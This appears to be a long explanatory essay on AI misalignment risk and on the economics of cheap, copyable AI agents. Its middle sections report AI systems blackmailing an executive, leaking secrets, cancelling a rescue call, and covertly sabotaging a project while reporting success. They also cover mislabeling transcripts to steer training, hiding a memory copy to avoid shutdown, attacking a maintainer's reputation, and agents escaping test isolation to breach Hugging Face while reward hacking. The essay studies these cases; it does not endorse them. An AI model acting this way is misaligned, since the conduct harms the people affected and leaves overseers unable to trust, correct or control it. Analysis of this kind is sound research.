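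Giving the prohibitions the right weight is also difficult. If a system's objection to lying is too weak, it will lie when the gain is large enough. If the objection is absolute, the system may focus so much on the tiny chance of saying something false that it stops being useful. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid absolute prohibitions, which means accepting that a strong enough incentive could in principle lead a system to violate them. The system would also have to refrain from building a second system that lied on its behalf.

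These difficulties would remain even if an AI system understood honesty exactly as people do. Strange motives would add to them by making it harder to predict what the system would do with its first real opportunity to seize power. Tests without such an opportunity can't fully show what it would do, and a system pretending to be safe could pass them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that training will mostly shape systems to achieve results, so prohibitions will be superficial and a clever enough system would get around them.

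Carlsmith thinks this approach could work for systems of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. Such systems could help with research on making their successors safe. He thinks relying on strange motives to restrain a superintelligence is extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

### When a difference becomes a conflict

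Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both can be satisfied if everything becomes a red cube. But if painting and cutting both need energy and there isn't enough for both, the two people will compete for it. Different goals lead to conflict only when both sides want something that can't satisfy them both. This can be a resource such as energy, or control over a decision, such as whether an AI system keeps running.

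Wanting power doesn't always make others less powerful. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each friend could get any pizza they wanted, so all of them have absolute power over the order at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could get their choice only if the others couldn't block it. An AI system that deferred to people could likewise have a lot of influence without taking any from them.

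For the conflict to involve a struggle for resources, the goals must also be long-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money for chess lessons. Likewise, an agent that cares only about its current task has little reason to gather resources it could use only later. It can still do damage, for instance by deleting files that get in its way, but its reason for conflict with people ends with the task. An agent with a goal for the next ten years could gain from years of preparation.

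Finally, the AI must have ways to act on its goals. A system with a strong drive to get more computing power would have few ways to do so if it could only answer questions about chemistry, but many if it had a company's passwords and a budget. According to Carlsmith, giving an AI more options can turn a tolerable flaw in its motives into a dangerous one, because its chance of success rises while its reluctance to try stays the same.

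Suppose a company has an agent manage its data centre for a year but wants to replace it after six months. If the agent's goal is a full year of good performance, it has a reason to stay in charge, and it and the company can't both get their way. If it also controls the backups and the staff's access, it has the means to resist. The company could remove the conflict by giving the agent a new goal each day, or make resistance much harder by keeping control of the backups and access. It would need neither precaution if the agent were willing to be replaced, but it would have to be sure of that. Where people can't be sure, trade and law offer other ways to live with agents whose goals differ from theirs.

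## What AI agents have done when their aims and instructions conflicted

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in simulations where the agents' goals conflict with their owners' plans to replace them. Agents have also gone against people's wishes outside simulations. The same act can have different motives. For example, an agent that blackmails an executive might be playing a role in a story, pursuing its task too zealously, acting on a moral objection or trying to survive.

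Researchers can test these explanations by changing the situation. If an agent still misbehaves when nobody plans to replace it, it probably isn't trying to survive. If it stops misbehaving when it has no assigned goal, it was probably too zealous about its task. Misbehaviour caused by a moral objection should depend on who would be harmed, and misbehaviour that comes from playing a role should depend on the character and the plot. The models' written reasoning provides further clues, but it may not match what produced their behaviour.

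### Blackmail at a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared this outlook. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair.

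The researchers adjusted the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive was out of reach. In another version, they removed the goal conflict and kept the threat of replacement. To test a goal conflict without a threat, they replaced the chance to blackmail with a request for confidential defence blueprints from a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal. They ran each model 100 times in each version.

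| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat | Blackmail, with a threat only | Leaking blueprints, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

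With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything.

GPT-4.1 often blackmailed Kyle when it had a goal to protect but not when it faced only replacement, so it was probably pursuing its task too zealously. That doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement. It had no assigned goal in those runs, and the emails said the new system had the same priorities and performed better. Claude Opus 4 might have been trying to survive, or playing the role of a threatened AI in a thriller.

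In these runs, some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, and others invented a rule that allowed them to protect themselves. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

Alex most likely leaked the blueprints out of zeal for whatever goal its instructions named. Self-preservation can't explain the leaks, because the emails guaranteed that Alex would stay in place. Claude Opus 4 leaked blueprints with each of eight goals, from 84% of runs with a goal about individual autonomy to 2% with a goal about putting ethical principles first.

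Direct prohibitions reduced blackmail and leaks by Claude Opus 4 but did not stop them. When it faced both a threat and a goal conflict, telling it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. Telling it not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%.

In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and Alex could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in the published results canceled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called this scenario extremely contrived.

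The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. In 107 of 500 runs, it concluded that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of those. In 324 runs, it concluded that it was in a test, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. This is evidence against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it knew that nothing was at stake. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

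### Why later Claude models passed the test

At first, Anthropic didn't know whether this behaviour came from pre-training or whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it. By May 2026, when it published *Teaching Claude why*, it thought that most of the behaviour came from pre-training and that post-training had failed to remove it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools.

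*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) argues that Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI also made it misbehave less, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Both results are good evidence that the model was playing a role, as the persona selection model predicts. But Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

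Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%, a smaller improvement than the researchers expected. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much text.

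According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. A perfect score is weak evidence of good character in Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

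Anthropic didn't train later models on those scenarios, so their perfect scores are more informative. Their training data might still have included descriptions of the test, which has been public since June 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

### When an AI objects to its instructions

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported new simulations in which models mostly had moral reasons to disobey. In one, an agent worked for an AI company on a project to change another model's internal concepts. The company planned to remove those related to introspection, and the agent had objected that the other model would then be unable to say it withdrew its consent. The project lead overruled the agent and restricted what it could post.

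The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs. It told the team in eight of those and acted covertly in the other 11. In one covert case, it reasoned that people would reverse any open resistance. It then altered the work so that the planned change had no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

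Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run. The other ten models never did, but they openly intervened in about a third of their runs, for example by putting the work on hold and telling the team. Nobody had authorised them to stop anything, so these interventions weren't obedience, but they left people able to overrule the models.

A moral objection is the obvious motive for intervening, but the scenario supplied that objection in earlier project messages attributed to the agent. A model could therefore have intervened because it cared about the other model's consent or because it was continuing the story of an employee whom nobody would listen to. The scenario doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro so often hid its actions when the other models almost never did.

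Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, and mentioned this suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. It could also have recognised the test in the other eight without mentioning it.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures. They developed this scenario mainly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different search might have found a scenario in which another model did worst. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of covert action runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never acted covertly in its 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

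Another experiment in the same work better isolates the motive. The researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. They asked each model whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when the prompt said that Anthropic would train future models to avoid whatever was labeled "non-compliant", and 3% of the time when it said that Anthropic would train them to avoid whatever was labeled "compliant". The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so the consequences of the label must have caused the difference. Even when the models could decline to give a label, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong one 17% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 27%.

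Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A similar experiment on values to which another model gives more weight might have produced a different ranking.

The Claude models were evidently trying to protect the refusals. In their reasoning, they often gave moral grounds, such as preventing future models from helping to monitor dissidents. But Opus 4.8 sometimes described the training as an attempt to change future versions of itself. In those cases, its motive resembles the desire to preserve one's own goals, which some theories of instrumental convergence predict.

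In another scenario, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 found that its fictional employer was preparing to publish a probably misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and the company went ahead. After the system blocked its attempt to contact outsiders, the agent gave a frightened junior employee evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. The agent had good reason to be concerned, but its instructions had also told it to do the right thing even when that was hard. In a revised version of the scenario run on 13 models, no model directly leaked confidential information in more than 3 of 20 runs.

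Only one of the published examples from 2026 looks mainly like self-preservation. An operator asked an agent based on Gemini to shut down, and the agent's instructions told it to comply. It wrote that it couldn't risk being deleted, then saved copies of its memory and hid one from the operator. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A rogue AI that copies itself to escape deletion is also a standard plot in fiction.

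### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

The simulation about closing down was based on an incident in early 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code, and Shambaugh rejected it. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent then published a personal attack on him, accusing him of discriminating against AI, belittling his work, and claiming that he was motivated by ego and fear of competition. The agent later apologised.

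MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to force Shambaugh to reverse his decision, so the agent's drive to complete its task is part of the explanation. But the article also resembles the angry posts people write when an open-source project rejects their work, and a model trained on such posts could easily have copied them. Knowing exactly what the owner told the agent would make it easier to tell whether the angry tone came from the model or from its instructions. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to survive, because rejecting its code didn't threaten it.

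Shambaugh called the incident a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour in the wild. It shows that an agent can harm someone's reputation without a researcher setting up a situation to tempt it, though a single case can't show how often agents do this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI was testing the model's ability to break into software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. To pass, each agent had to break into a particular program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and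 get online.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate independently. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started weren't involved.

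Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into the programs, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

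Eagerness to pass the test best explains how the attack began. OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged the habits the attack required. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded some of this behavior. In one case, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking, an agent told to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score.

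To get information for the others, some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, so a desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Agents also adopted each other's aims. One paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

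The agents had much the same goal, but they sometimes came into conflict over limited computing resources. One complained that other agents' activity was blocking its work and that they had ignored requests to pause.

Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and one called the attack clearly unethical. Some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Agents from the same company, given the same kind of test, responded differently to the same moral problem.

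The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions and surrounding software. When OpenAI later used the standard ChatGPT set-up in the same test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If the model had a very strong drive of its own to attack, it should have been harder to suppress. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits the incident in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. That doesn't mean the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

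The independent investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators noted the removals they considered important. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents to analyse most of them, and they say these agents were often unreliable. But their conclusions about the scorer are based on more than 1,000 transcripts, far more than most accounts of AI misbehaviour use.

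### Anthropic's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report. That is about one incident for every 47,000 times Claude had access. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because many of those runs may have given Claude no reason to attack anything.

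Anthropic judged Claude's actions to be misaligned but narrow. Claude never stopped trying to solve its assigned exercises, never tried to coordinate with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop the task. It may have acted this way because it thought the websites were part of a simulation. To test this, the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. It therefore probably attacked because it was eager to complete the exercise, though a model that had seen many simulations might have found a clear warning less convincing.

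Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the risk report, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz objects that the report concentrates on AI systems that cause harm on purpose. He argues that most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, because the agents were pursuing something else. An agent that harms people while pursuing a high score can be as dangerous as one that intends to harm them.

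### How much of this evidence survives the sceptics' objections

Quanta Magazine argued in April 2026 that people tell misleading stories about AI by leaving out what researchers told it to do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and helped when it lost track of the task. Geoffrey Hinton cited a chatbot copying itself to another server as evidence that it didn't want to be shut down. In a similar test by Apollo Research, researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered.

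On this view, chatbots are improvising in scenes that people wrote, and AI companies publicise the results because frightening stories make their products look powerful. The objection applies strongly to the blackmail tests. Anthropic itself warned that its prompts put many important facts close together, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The company compared this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play should be fired later. Similarly, an affair mentioned in a short set of emails looks like something the plot will need.

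The prompts never told the models to blackmail anyone, yet most of the models tested did so at least sometimes. LawAI, which publishes commentary on law and AI, points out that GPT-4.5 weighed the risks and ethics of blackmail against the threat to its existence before it wrote the email. A court would treat such reasoning in a person as intent. However, the written reasoning doesn't rule out role-play, since an actor can speak a murderer's lines without wanting anyone dead. The tests are good evidence that the 2025 models would take harmful actions in such stories, but weak evidence that they wanted to survive.

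The experiment with misleading labels is much stronger evidence. It was also artificial, but the researchers changed only the consequences of each label, and the Claude models' answers changed with them. A model playing a principled character might do the same, but people who relied on its labels would still get false information. The agents that hid a copy of their memory or coached an employee are individual examples, which show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

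The attack on Hugging Face, which happened three months after *Quanta Magazine* published its criticism, is the hardest case to dismiss. Nobody had written a story for the agents to act out, although they sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective", as characters in science fiction might. The marketing explanation is also less convincing, because the attack hit another company and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

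In real incidents, AI agents seem mostly to have pursued their tasks too zealously, with little sign of a drive to survive. This supports the sceptics' view that people are too quick to see human desires in AI, but it is only slightly reassuring about safety. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who shares much of their scepticism, told *Quanta Magazine* that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

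## What cheap and copyable agents change

OpenAI could run tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Training the model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

Cost determines how many agents exist and affects how much work people give them. A company that would never pay a person $50 to double-check an invoice might have an agent check every invoice for ten cents each. Once the company has stopped hiring people who can do that work, it will struggle to do without the agents, even if they start causing trouble.

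### How many copies can run at once

The basic formula is

copies running at once = available computing power / computing power one copy uses.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of the first quantity. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. About half of that computing power went to research and training, and the other half, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, ran models for users.

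An earlier estimate helps with the second quantity. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or roughly 460 tokens per second per chip. A leading agent puts out about 100 tokens per second while it works, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). One copy therefore takes up about 0.22 of a chip, and OpenAI could run

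870,000 / 0.22 ≈ 4 million copies.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because newer models may need more or less computing power per token. It also covers only one company. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that much of the world's AI computing power was outside the top laboratories.

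Four million copies may do more or less work than four million people. Epoch AI converted tokens into human labour in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match 80 million people. The second uses the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that took a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

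Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed building tools instead of agents, reached a much larger number in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed that training the first human-level AI, in about 2036, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky put that many copies at 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

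| | OpenAI, end of 2025 | Karnofsky's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second available to run copies | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²² |
| Operations per second for one copy | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Copies running at once | 4 million | 300 million |

Today's copies need about half the computing power that Karnofsky assumed, so the difference comes entirely from the hardware, which is about 150 times as powerful in his scenario. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 150-fold increase would take less than four years, though few industries have kept up such growth for long. The more important difference is that each of Karnofsky's copies could do anything a person can do from a computer, which current agents can't.

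More capable agents may also each need more computing power. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if models perform better by reasoning for longer, a developer can run fewer copies at once, and the first human-level systems will be more expensive. If each copy needed ten times the computing power to get the best results, OpenAI's 4 million copies would fall to 400,000. Forecasters who expect rapid gains in efficiency predict the opposite. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

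Copies also share faults. If each of a million employees independently had a 1% chance of being an embezzler, about 10,000 would be. If a model has a 1% chance of being an embezzler, there is a 99% chance that all million copies of it are honest and a 1% chance that they are all embezzlers. Real copies vary more than this, because what each one does depends on what it has read. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, some of the agents refused to join the attack.

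### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, with data to March 2025, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost $25 next year and about 60 cents the year after. Across six tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

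Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices for the cheapest class of models halved only every 1.1 years. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because Epoch AI measured the price of a fixed level of ability, whereas someone who always buys from the cheapest class gets a better model each year as well as a lower price.

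AI can now do some expert work very cheaply. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. If an expert's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, Epoch AI's figure for a software engineer, a full day costs at least 130 times as much. But physicists had already found good questions and turned them into calculations with definite answers. Chandra and colleagues note that research reaches that stage late.

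Harder and less well-defined work costs more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $27 a task at its highest setting, and one task in twenty cost more than $90. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) budgeted $300 for each attempt by a model at one of 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and its other 66 attempts each used the full $300. Counting the failures, each success cost at least $9,900, which is still very little for settling a question that mathematicians had left open.

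Total spending has risen even as prices have fallen. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. By November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a growth rate that matches these two figures. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but few employers spend anything like this on an employee's tools.

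In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had made Britain burn more coal. Cheaper AI work could likewise increase total spending on it. If the price falls tenfold and people buy a hundred times as much, they spend ten times as much. People also move on to harder tasks as soon as the easy ones become cheap. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that improving models' results by having them reason for longer adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost can be high at first but soon falls, because reaching the same ability becomes cheaper. On that view, an agent that only a rich laboratory can afford this year will be affordable to ordinary companies within a few years.

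OpenAI's experience also shows how organisations come to depend on agents. Several of its teams held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team ended its sessions. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to one kind of training on those models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that has to stop using one dangerous model may therefore just switch to another, which reduces the danger only if the replacement is safer.

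### Hanson's emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson explores the purest case of cheap, human-like agents. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The simulation, which he calls an emulation or "em", has the person's memories, skills and wants. It can do any desk job the person could do, and its owner can copy it like any other file.

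Suppose a million programmers earn $80 an hour, and running an em of one of them costs $2 an hour. Whoever runs a copy makes $78 an hour, so people make more copies. Each additional programmer is worth less to employers, so the wage falls until it reaches about $2 and copying is no longer profitable. If the wage halves each time the number of programmers doubles, it reaches $2 at 40 million programmers. Human programmers then have to accept $2 an hour or find other work.

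Human workers can resist low pay by refusing it, but this works poorly when workers can be copied. If 999 ems out of 1,000 refuse to work for $2 an hour and one accepts, employers can fill every job with copies of that one. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, selected for being productive and willing to live this way. Some copies would exist for only a few hours, to do one task. People who owned shares or land could become rich as the economy grew, but those who had only their labour to sell would need support.

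Several parts of this also apply to AI trained on text. Developers can copy a model without limit, run it faster than a person thinks, and stop it when the job ends. Buyers can replace one system with another that accepts worse conditions. The economic argument depends only on the copies being cheap and able to do the work, not on what goes on inside them.

Other parts of Hanson's scenario don't carry over to language models. An em has all of a person's abilities, while language models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so people keep the jobs that depend on the tasks the models do poorly. An em would certainly have human wants, including a wish to survive and to have some time to itself, because it would be a working copy of someone who had them. The evidence that language models have such wants is much weaker. The conflict in Hanson's scenario is close to an ordinary labour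 dispute in which the workers are software. With language models, the people who lose their wages may have a dispute with the owners of AI even if the AI wants nothing.

Nobody pays wages to a language model, so the equivalent of the em's wage is the price the model's developer charges. Competition pushes that price towards the cost of running the model only if customers can switch to another developer. A company far ahead of its rivals could charge $70 an hour for work that costs it $2, which would protect human wages for a while and make the company extremely rich. Models whose weights anyone can download make it harder to keep charging that much, because any company with suitable chips can run them.

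### What happens to human wages

Many economists doubt that wages would fall as far as they do for Hanson's ems. One argument, which the economics writer Noah Smith made in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), relies on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

Suppose an hour on a server is worth $100 when it designs chips, and the same hour could do four hours of a clerk's work. Moving the server to clerical work would cost $25 for each hour of the clerk's time that it replaced, so an employer would rather pay a clerk anything up to $25 an hour. In general,

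highest wage = value of a server-hour / hours of human work it could replace.

The clerk keeps the job because the server is busy. But if servers become so plentiful that the next hour on one is worth only $10, the clerk's highest possible wage falls to $2.50. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to do, but not that they can live on the pay. The same limit applies in Hanson's scenario, where factories keep building computers until a server-hour is worth little more than it costs to provide.

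Another argument is that automating some tasks can raise demand for people to do the rest. If a hospital automates its diagnoses and paperwork but still needs nurses, it can treat more patients and will compete harder for nurses. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) how essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold back a whole economy, which keeps the people who do them valuable. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that wages can rise for a long time while some tasks still need people, but can collapse if machines can do every task.

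In Pascual Restrepo's model (*We Won't Be Missed*, 2025), AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a person. Wages needn't be lower than they are now, since that computing power might be valuable. But labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero as the rest of the economy grows.

Output can also rise while wages fall. In an example from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), the share of tasks that need a person falls from 65% to 55% with no added AI capacity. Output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%, because workers get a smaller share of a slightly larger total. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and all the models leave out work that customers want done by a person. But the economists' replies depend on computing power staying scarce or some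 essential work still needing people, and cheaper, more capable agents make both conditions less likely to hold.

### Competition selects among agents

When agents are cheap, companies can try many kinds and keep the ones that do best. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this amounts to natural selection. He says natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that each generation resembles the last, and that some variants spread faster than others.

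AI agents can meet all of these conditions. Companies give them different goals, instructions and tools. Developers build new models from earlier ones, or reuse their data and training methods. A successful agent gets more customers, computing power and imitators. Traits can spread this way even if nobody intended them. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, which became more alike as rivals copied the features that had made Chrome popular.

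A small advantage is enough if selection has time to work. Suppose 1% of agents cut corners, and companies make 10% more copies of them than of careful agents in each round. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after *n* rounds it is

1.1ⁿ / 99.

The corner-cutters become the majority after 49 rounds. That takes about four years if each round lasts a month, and seven weeks if each lasts a day.

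Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. An agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. An agent that makes itself hard to remove, perhaps by becoming part of a power grid or a bank's software, will tend to last longer. Even if most developers build agents that put people first, a few developers who don't could take their customers.

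But people currently do most of the selecting, as they do with domestic animals. Dogs and dairy cows are among the most successful large animals on Earth because they suit us, and farmers don't breed from bulls that attack them. Likewise, an AI model spreads when customers pay for it and its developer keeps it in service. A reputation for deleting files or blackmailing executives would hurt its sales. If companies kept making 10% fewer copies of agents that cut corners than of other agents, the ones that cut corners would become steadily rarer.

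This is a good objection as long as people can see what they are selecting. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers choose agents that seem useful, and Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread by only appearing useful. Many models prefer questions whose honest answers would be welcome, and this preference could easily survive such selection because customers rarely complain about bad news they never receive. Competition can also make buyers accept a faster agent despite faults they do see, if a rival is already profiting from it.

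The comparison with livestock no longer holds if agents copy themselves without anyone's approval. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines reproduce unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and machines make only more machines, leaving people with nothing to consume. This result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, so inspecting agents before copying them could prevent it.

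Exact copying can also slow selection because it leaves less variation among agents. Four million copies of one model differ in little besides their instructions and saved notes. Agents vary more when many companies adapt many different models, which is roughly how customers use AI now.

### Whether markets discipline agents that divert resources

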